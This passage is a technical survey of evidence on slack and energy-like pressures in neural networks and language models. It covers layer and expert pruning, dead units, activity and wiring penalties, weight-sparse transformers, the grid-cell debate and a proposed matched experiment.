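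Long answers leave more room for small errors to add up. If removing a layer adds a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake at each token, a one-token answer is almost unaffected, but only 5% of 3,000-token answers avoid such a mistake. But length can't be the whole explanation. Gromov and colleagues found that MMLU scores stayed flat even when Llama-2-70B wrote out its reasoning first. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, found that a model trained on nearly 100 billion tokens after losing layers was still worse at simple arithmetic that needs no long answer.

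### Why deep layers contribute less

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped layers in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the later layers' outputs changed, mostly on ten GSM8K problems. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later layers or on predictions for later tokens, but it changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The second half of the model seems to be in use, making many separate adjustments to the next-token probabilities.

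Csordás and colleagues also found that harder maths problems didn't shift computation to deeper layers. The evidence is mixed, though, because *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports that some larger models need fewer layers to reach a plausible answer on easier tasks.

Sun and colleagues attribute the small effect of deep layers to where models normalise. Most current models normalise each block's input but not the residual stream, so the stream grows with depth and later blocks change its direction less. If every block added an independent vector of length 1, the fifth block would change the stream's direction by about 27 degrees and the 65th by only about 7. To test this explanation, they trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they normalised. In the model that normalised after adding each block's output to the stream, the deep layers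 mattered most and the early ones least.

Later layers could compensate by learning larger weights, but Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay discourages this. Weight decay may therefore leave some layers underused.

Sun and colleagues' remedy is to multiply the normalised input to layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ, which lowered the loss in models of up to 7 billion parameters. However, *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that this scaling didn't help models use their depth better on any of three measures, whereas adding layers gradually during training did.

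A layer may contribute little more because of a problem with training than because the model has too many layers. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), models with the usual normalisation stopped improving beyond 256 layers and got worse at 512, while models using DeepNet, a design for very deep transformers, improved at every depth tested.

### Units that never respond

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, a family of ReLU models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran more than 20 million tokens of varied text through the models and counted the "dead" feed-forward units, those that always output zero. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of units were dead. All the layers with many dead units were in the first half of the network. The 350-million-parameter model, which normalises after each block, had no dead units.

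Voita and colleagues counted how often units activated but didn't measure the harm from deleting them. Deleting a dead unit can't change predictions on the text they used, but it might on other text. OPT trained on 180 billion tokens. A unit that responds to one token in 10 million would have activated about 18,000 times during training, yet it would have about a 14% chance of staying inactive for 20 million tokens. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that some dead units may detect very rare patterns.

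Dead units are also weak evidence of whether training penalises activity. Silent units would add nothing to an activity penalty, so it would not remove them and might even create more, whereas a penalty for maintaining units, active or not, would remove them. The count also doesn't show how many units a model could do without, since Wild and Anderson's narrower model again left many units unused and performed worse. Researchers can't repeat the count directly on SwiGLU models because exact zeros are rare in them.

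### Removing experts

The strongest evidence of slack in recent models comes from mixture-of-experts models. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, scored each expert by the average size of its contribution, counting only tokens for which the router chose it:

Sⱼ = average of gⱼ(x) · ‖Eⱼ(x)‖

They then deleted the lowest-scoring experts in every layer, without any retraining. Qwen3-Coder-480B has 160 experts per layer and Kimi-K2 has 384. These are the scores, in percent, before and after removing half of them:

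| Test | Qwen3-Coder, all experts | Half removed | Kimi-K2, all experts | Half removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short coding problems | 63.6 | 61.9 | 63.1 | 62.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 54.0 | 52.2 | 55.4 | 57.6 |
| Tool use over several turns | 38.0 | 37.1 | 35.5 | 16.4 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 75.0 | 69.2 | 78.0 | 64.3 |

Each model was pruned only once, so small differences may be due to chance. Even so, half the experts were close to surplus for coding. Removing them did lower multiple-choice scores, and Kimi-K2 lost more than half its score on multi-turn tool use. Multiple-choice tests detected damage that coding tests did not, the reverse of what happened with layers.

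The text used to score the experts largely determines which abilities survive pruning. When Lasby and colleagues scored experts on general web text instead of code, coding accuracy fell sharply, in several cases to zero. Deleting the experts that the router chose least often also reduced Qwen3-Coder's SWE-bench score to zero. Some rarely used experts must therefore be essential when the router does choose them, like the tennis unit that weight decay removed in the earlier example.

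Other tests show further kinds of damage. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) compressed ten models and tried them on five business tasks. Common failures included broken formatting, text that ran on without stopping, and English phrases in answers that should have been in another language. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) removed 30% of a model's feed-forward capacity and tested it on 14 coding problems that the original model solved reliably. The smaller model still solved each problem at least once in 512 tries, but its success rate on a single try fell from 96.3% to 29.9%. Its average answer grew from 436 to 1,873 tokens so, counting failed tries, each correct answer took almost 14 times as many tokens.

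Removing experts doesn't reduce activity in these models, because the router still selects eight experts for each token. The experiments therefore test how many stored units a model needs, which corresponds to upkeep in the brain. They don't show how much the model's activity could be reduced.

### Redundancy in brains and models

Brains can also lose parts without obvious harm. People with Parkinson's disease usually notice symptoms only after many of the dopamine-producing neurons in one part of the midbrain have died. Neurons die and their signals are noisy, so spare neurons make a brain more robust. A model gains nothing from spares of this kind, because its weights don't fail during ordinary training.

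A layer can be useful even if the model works almost as well without it. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) proposes that similar layers lower the loss by averaging out each other's errors. If 40 layers make independent errors of equal size, removing one raises the average squared error by only 2.6%, while removing 20 doubles it.

Redundancy alone is poor evidence that a system is under no pressure to save energy, since natural selection can favour a redundant neuron if the errors it prevents matter more than the energy it uses. Idle parts are better evidence, because pressure to save the energy needed to maintain them would favour removing them.

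Gromov and colleagues suggest that models trained on more tokens per parameter have less unused capacity, which fits the finding that such models lose more performance when quantized. But the group's own pruning results are inconclusive. The 7- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models both kept their MMLU scores until roughly half their layers were removed, even though Meta had trained both on the same 2 trillion tokens, or about 290 and 29 tokens per parameter. The models also differ in depth, and MMLU is an insensitive test. Removing layers from successive checkpoints of one training run would be a better comparison.

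### Short of width, with layers to spare

A model can be short of one resource and have too much of another, because each resource has its own shadow price (the reduction in loss from one more unit of it). Suppose limited width adds 0.4 to a model's loss, limited depth adds 0.1, and each contribution is inversely proportional to its resource. Making the model 1% wider then lowers the loss by about 0.004, and making it 1% deeper lowers it by about 0.001. Widening adds about twice as many parameters but lowers the loss about four times as much, so it is the better use of extra parameters.

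Csordás and colleagues suspect that real models have a similar imbalance. If the later layers work independently, the residual stream must already hold everything they need at once, so its width may be the bottleneck. For the deepest standard models in *LayerRoPE*, the measured benefit of more layers was zero or negative. In principle a model could leave the extra layers unused, so the true shadow price can't be negative, but training doesn't always find that solution.

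The effect of pruning also depends on which part of the model is cut. *COMPACT* (2025) reports that removing layers leaves performance intact up to a threshold, after which it collapses, while narrowing the feed-forward layers and trimming the vocabulary lowers MMLU scores gradually. An argument based on scarce dimensions could therefore hold for a model's residual stream even if the model has more layers than it needs.

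### How to measure slack

Before applying an energy argument to a model, researchers can check whether the resource it assumes to be scarce really is:

1. **Choose the resource that the argument limits.** For an argument about upkeep, remove units, layers or experts. For one about sparse firing, limit how many units can be active for each token.
2. **Remove several different amounts.** A single small cut can miss a threshold. Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, fitted curves to the damage in ten dense models and one mixture-of-experts model, and identified points beyond which recovery was infeasible.
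3. **Retrain briefly on broad text.** Give the intact model the same extra training, so that the comparison isolates the effect of the removal.
4. **Compare the loss on a broad test set that neither model has seen.** Report it separately for each kind of text. If the loss rises by 1 on a subject that makes up 0.1% of the tokens, the overall average rises by only 0.001.
5. **Test long answers on a single try.** *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that early layers matter most for likelihood scores, while middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning, so loss alone can miss some of the damage.
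6. **Repeat the test in different parts of the model.** *DepthBench* (2026) warns that the first few layers can dominate an average over all layers and hide differences among the rest.

Retraining a model after removing layers can matter more than which layers are removed. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), removing a random 25% of layers worked about as well after retraining as removing carefully chosen ones. But when 50% of layers were removed, the best method kept 42% of normal performance, compared with 21% for random removal.

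Dividing the rise in loss by the amount removed gives a rough estimate of the shadow price. The estimate is probably too high, because a model trained at the smaller size usually adapts better than one that loses parts later. If the loss and the long answers barely change, the resource isn't scarce at that point in the model. If they get clearly worse, the resource is useful, but the energy argument still depends on a pressure that rises with activity.

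## Experiments that add an explicit cost

Researchers can also add a penalty on a model's activity and measure how its predictions change. If ordinary training already penalised activity, any further reduction would noticeably worsen the predictions, but if it doesn't, the first reductions should barely affect them.

The single unit from earlier has a prediction loss of ½(1 − h)², so its activation h is 1 without a penalty. Adding a penalty of 0.1 per unit of activation lowers h to 0.9 and raises the prediction loss by 0.005. If training already contained a hidden penalty of 0.5, h would start at 0.5. The same added penalty would again lower h by 0.1, to 0.4, but the prediction loss would rise by 0.055, eleven times as much. An experiment therefore has to report both how far activity falls and how much performance drops.

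### Recurrent networks that minimise their input

Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks whose units send signals to one another over time. The networks saw handwritten digits in numerical order. Each of the 784 units received the brightness x of one pixel, through a connection that training couldn't change, plus a signal p from the other units. Training minimised only the average size of the sum, called the preactivation:

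|p + x|

This is lowest when p = −x, so a network does best by predicting each image and cancelling it. The ten trained networks learned to inhibit the next digit in the sequence. On average, about 17 units in each network carried predictions, and about 552 responded differently when a digit appeared out of order. When the researchers disabled the prediction units, the network's energy use stopped falling as the sequence went on. Disabling the same number of other units had little effect.

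For comparison, Ali and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on the units' outputs, which is closer to the energy used per spike. These networks were less active, but only because of strong, imprecise inhibition that would take a lot of synaptic energy in a brain. Adding a penalty on the weights made their estimated energy use competitive, but the inhibition stayed broad. The sharp predictions therefore depended on penalising preactivation rather than activity. For example, a ReLU unit with a preactivation of −5 outputs zero but still incurs a penalty of 5.

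Ali and colleagues acknowledge that minimising preactivation amounts to predicting the input, and argue only that they did not build in the division into prediction units and error units. A review by Kim, Larsen and Parkes (2023), *Shaping dynamical neural computations using spatiotemporal constraints*, cites the experiment as evidence that limiting activity can help a network learn. But saving energy was the network's whole task, so the experiment can't show how much it would reduce performance on another task.

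In *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025) showed patches of natural scenes to a recurrent network, in an order that a person's eyes might follow. The network also received the direction and distance of each eye movement. When trained to minimise preactivation, it learned to inhibit the patch it was about to see and to keep track of where in the whole scene it was looking. A linear readout recovered the horizontal and vertical positions with R² values of 0.91 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

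Disabling the 22 units (of 4,096) that contributed most to this readout removed the advantage over a network trained without eye-movement signals. Networks with the same architecture that learned to classify objects, or to give similar codes to patches of the same scene, used more energy and didn't develop the position code, so ordinary training on those tasks evidently didn't have the same effect. The comparison replaced the whole objective, though, rather than adding an energy penalty to a network already learning to classify. Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025) extended the approach to spiking neurons in *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*.

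### Penalties on wiring

In 2023, Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues placed the 100 units of a recurrent network at fixed positions in a three-dimensional box. The network had to remember a goal and then choose a step towards it. Each connection had a penalty that rose with its strength and length, and also depended on how easily signals could travel between the two units by other routes. The comparison networks had an ordinary L1 penalty on their weights, regardless of distance.

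Both kinds of network could learn the task. The spatial penalty made networks more modular, with dense connections inside groups of units and few between them, as in the brain. But many units in these networks responded to a mixture of task variables rather than to just one.

In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025) trained spiking networks with 128 hidden neurons to recognise spoken digits. The neurons could move during training, and the delay between two neurons was equal to the distance between them. Some networks had an L1 penalty on their weights. In others, the penalty on each weight was also proportional to the distance between the neurons it connected.

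Modularity kept rising as the penalty got stronger in networks with the distance penalty, but peaked at a weaker setting in networks without it. Accuracy fell as the L1 penalty increased. At the strongest setting, networks without a distance penalty no longer used their recurrent connections, and the researchers could remove them without losing accuracy. Some local organisation appeared even with no penalty. Removing the longest connections showed that networks with learned positions relied more on short connections than did networks in which each delay could vary separately.

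The positions of the units can also matter. According to *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, only spatially embedded networks predicted activity in human brain scans, and only when their units were arranged like the real brain regions. The networks acquired this geometry early and partly lost it as they learned the task.

A constraint can also be part of the learning rule. Inoue and colleagues trained networks with a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. They kept all weights nonnegative and made units compete. On three audiovisual datasets, these networks kept less irrelevant information about the input than equally sparse networks trained by backpropagation. Their accuracy was slightly lower on some of the datasets.

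Shallow networks trained by backpropagation with a nonnegativity constraint came close to the same result, so the constraint may matter more than the Hebbian rule. The Hebbian rule rescales each layer so that, for every input, the most active unit outputs almost exactly 1, and it doesn't reward low activity.

### Penalising activity in language models

These small networks are more like brains than like transformers, but engineers have also added an activity penalty to language models, mainly to make them faster. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained models with gated ReLU units and added the average size of the feed-forward activations, multiplied by a small coefficient, to the loss. They varied the coefficient and report that mild penalties made over 99% of activations zero, with a negligible effect on performance in later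 tests.

Luo and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of the units in one ReLU model were active without a penalty. If the same share would have been active here, 99% sparsity means that the penalty cut activity to less than a sixth. The reduction was also uneven across tokens, and Cetin and colleagues found that the tokens with the most active units often used orders of magnitude more than the average. A penalty on activity allows this variation, whereas using a fixed number of experts does not.

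Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026), in *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating*, added the penalty partway through training. They started from models with up to 5.8 billion parameters and replaced the SiLU function in each gate with one that is identical for positive inputs and zero for negative ones. The penalty coefficient λ then adjusted itself at every step:

λ ← 1.03λ if too few activations are zero, and λ ← λ/1.03 if too many are

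This rule also prevents uniform rescaling from getting around the penalty. Scaling down all the gate activations would not add zeros, so λ would keep rising.

The comparison model, which kept SiLU and trained on the same number of tokens without a penalty, had a loss of 2.145. One version of the sparse model, with 90% of its gate activations at zero, had a loss of about 2.165, or 0.93% higher. That version also had a less compute-intensive gate and a different distribution of parameters, which slightly improved dense models, so the penalty alone may raise the loss by more than 0.93%. Switching an existing model to ordinary ReLU without the penalty left it below 80% sparsity.

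These results are good evidence that ordinary training doesn't penalise activity much, since most of it can be eliminated with a small increase in loss. Removing activations after training works less well. Lomeli and colleagues cite Szatkowski and colleagues' finding that an 8-billion-parameter model could lose at most 40% of its activations before its quality fell by 1%. The two measures of quality differ, but a model trained without a penalty on activity would plausibly need retraining to work with less of it.

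Both projects penalised every activation at the same rate. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) comes closer to how the brain uses energy, since a spike uses more energy if it reaches more synapses. Its penalty approximates the number of nonzero activations and weights each layer by the number of operations that a zero activation there would save. The penalty starts low and increases slowly, so that the model doesn't become too sparse before it has learned important features.

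A model with fewer active units does not necessarily have more selective ones. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues tested selectivity with an activation function called SoLU, which multiplies each unit's input by its softmax weight. This preserves large values and suppresses smaller ones in the same layer. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, summarise the result as a larger share of units that respond to a single concept, with no loss in prediction quality. But Elhage and colleagues had to normalise the layer's output to keep the predictions good, and they suspected that this made features hidden in small activations recoverable, which is consistent with the earlier condition on rescaling.

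### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the connections in GPT-2-style models trained on Python code. After each update, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activity, though less strictly, by keeping only the largest quarter of the values at each point.

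The researchers then took 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, and searched for the smallest part of the model that could do each one. In sparse models, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as in dense models with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for closing strings uses one unit that detects an opening quotation mark and another that distinguishes single from double. An attention head then copies the type of quotation mark to the end of the string. Removing a circuit badly damaged the model's performance on its task, which shows that the model relied on it.

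Part of the 16-fold difference arises because the researchers counted connections, and a sparse matrix has fewer of them. If 20 units read from 20 channels, a dense matrix connects them with 400 weights, while a matrix with 1% as many weights, placed at random, connects them with four on average. The sparse model would therefore have a lower count even if both models divided the work among their units in the same way. The readable circuits are better evidence that the units changed, although only some of the units in them responded to a single concept across all the training text.

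Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether individual weights could be interpreted. They set one weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. They counted the weight as interpretable only if the rule held up on ten new samples of text. By this test, 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models were interpretable, compared with 0.4% of those in Pythia-70m, a dense model.

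The fairest comparison is between two models with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories. In the sparse model, 9.6% of the weights were interpretable, compared with 1.5% in the dense one. But the sparse model had only about 2% as many connections, so it had fewer interpretable weights in total. In a layer with room for a million weights, the sparse model would have about 1,900 interpretable weights out of 20,000, and the dense model would have 15,000 out of a million. Sparse training therefore raised the rate by removing most of the uninterpretable weights.

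Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Making a model sparser at a fixed total size raised its loss, while making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights improved both loss and interpretability. But allowing only one nonzero weight in 1,000 is far more drastic than a small initial reduction, so the extra computation doesn't rule out a mild pressure against connections in ordinary training.

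A limit on connections resembles the cost of building and maintaining synapses, not the cost of spikes, because a connection counts the same whether or not a signal passes through it. It can still affect activity indirectly. As Gao and colleagues removed more weights, the values in the residual stream became more uneven, with a few large ones among many small ones. Adding a moderate limit on activity helped, but too strict a limit worsened the tradeoff between loss and circuit size.

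Topographic language models add a different spatial penalty. In TopoLM, which Neil Rathi and colleagues introduced in 2024, each unit has a position on a grid, and an extra term in the loss encourages nearby units to respond to the same text. Units that respond to verbs, for instance, can then form clusters, much as related neurons do in the cortex. TopoLM shows that a spatial constraint can organise a transformer's units, but it doesn't test a penalty on energy use, because the extra term depends on correlations between units, which don't change if every activation doubles.

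### A warning from grid cells

When a network trained with an explicit cost develops brain-like units, another part of the set-up may be responsible. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns grid cells. Several groups trained recurrent networks on path integration (working out one's position from one's own speed and direction) and reported units that fired in a grid pattern. They took this as a sign that the task, together with general constraints, explains grid cells in animals.

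In 2022, Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained more than 11,000 such networks. Nearly all learned the task, but few developed grid-like units. These units appeared when the network had to report its position as the activity of simulated place cells (neurons that fire at one location) with a ring of inhibition around each firing field, and only for some field widths. Simpler encodings of position, such as plain coordinates or fields without the ring, didn't produce them.

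Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had reported grid units in 2019, replied that their theory had predicted this. Such a network builds the target pattern from waves, and learning favours the waves that contribute most to it. For a target with a plain Gaussian field of width σ, the strength of a wave with spatial frequency k is

exp(−σ²k²/2)

which is highest at k = 0, so no particular spacing stands out. Subtracting a second Gaussian twice as wide, with the same total, gives

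exp(−σ²k²/2) − exp(−2σ²k²)

This peaks at k ≈ 0.96/σ, a wavelength of about 6.5σ. If activity also can't be negative, the theory predicts that waves in three directions combine into a hexagonal grid. On this view, the failed networks support the theory, because most of them lacked a condition it requires.

The same calculation illustrates Schaeffer and colleagues' objection. Neighbouring peaks of the hexagonal grid are about 1.15 wavelengths apart, or 7.5σ, so a researcher who sets σ to 10 centimetres gets a grid spacing of about 75 centimetres. Schaeffer and colleagues also argued that real place cells don't have the required shape, and they responded again in 2023. The two sides largely agree that the encoding determines whether grids appear, but they still disagree about whether it is a reasonable assumption about the brain or builds the result into the model.

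Energy experiments are open to the same objection. In Ali and colleagues' networks, the fixed input and the use of preactivation made prediction the best solution. Whittington and colleagues' ablations are more convincing because they removed each constraint in turn. An equally convincing test on transformers would have to vary the cost while holding everything else fixed, and report the settings in which the cost has no effect.

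### A test on matched transformers

Such a test could use ReLU models with 124 million parameters, each trained on 2.5 billion tokens. Researchers would train models with every combination of three levels of weight decay (0, 0.1 and 0.3) and three levels of an activity penalty (none, weak and strong), using three random starting points for each. In three more runs without decay or a penalty, they would adjust the learning rate to match the effective rate at a decay of 0.1. These runs would use 32-bit precision because D'Angelo and colleagues' matched runs diverged in bfloat16. All 30 runs would take about 120 hours on a GPU that sustains 125 trillion operations per second, plus extra time for the 32-bit runs.

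A plain L1 penalty would let the models escape by rescaling. One alternative is to charge each unit for its effect on the residual stream:

c · Σᵢ |hᵢ| · ‖wᵢ‖ / ‖x‖

Here wᵢ is the unit's column of outgoing weights and x is the stream before the block's output is added. The penalty stays the same if the activations shrink and the outgoing weights grow to match, or if the whole stream shrinks. At a given activation, units with larger outgoing weights receive a larger penalty.

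All the models should then process the same new text, so that researchers can compare:

- the prediction loss without the penalty;
- the share of units active per token, and how often each unit is active across the text;
- how well the best single unit detects a concept, compared with the best 64 together, using the same number of tokens with and without the concept;
- the largest activation in the residual stream.

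Several views make different predictions:

| View | Effect of weight decay | Effect of the activity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Decay already acts as an activity cost | Fewer active units, even compared with the run at a matched learning rate | Large without decay, but small and costly with it |
| Ordinary training has no activity cost | Mainly removes rarely used units | Much less activity for almost no loss, at every level of decay |
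| The size of training steps makes units sparse | The same sparsity as in the run at a matched learning rate | Reduces activity further, at every level of decay |
| The energy theorems extend to transformers | Little change in selectivity by itself | More selective units, especially when combined with decay |

No known study has run this test on transformers. Lomeli and colleagues come closest. They trained models with and without the penalty and compared them with a dense model on the same training budget. Their results favour the second row over the first, but don't separate the effects of decay and learning rate. The last three rows can all be true at once. If the penalty makes units less active but no more selective, researchers should repeat the test with wider layers before rejecting the last row, since a model with too few units may have to mix features however strong the penalty is.
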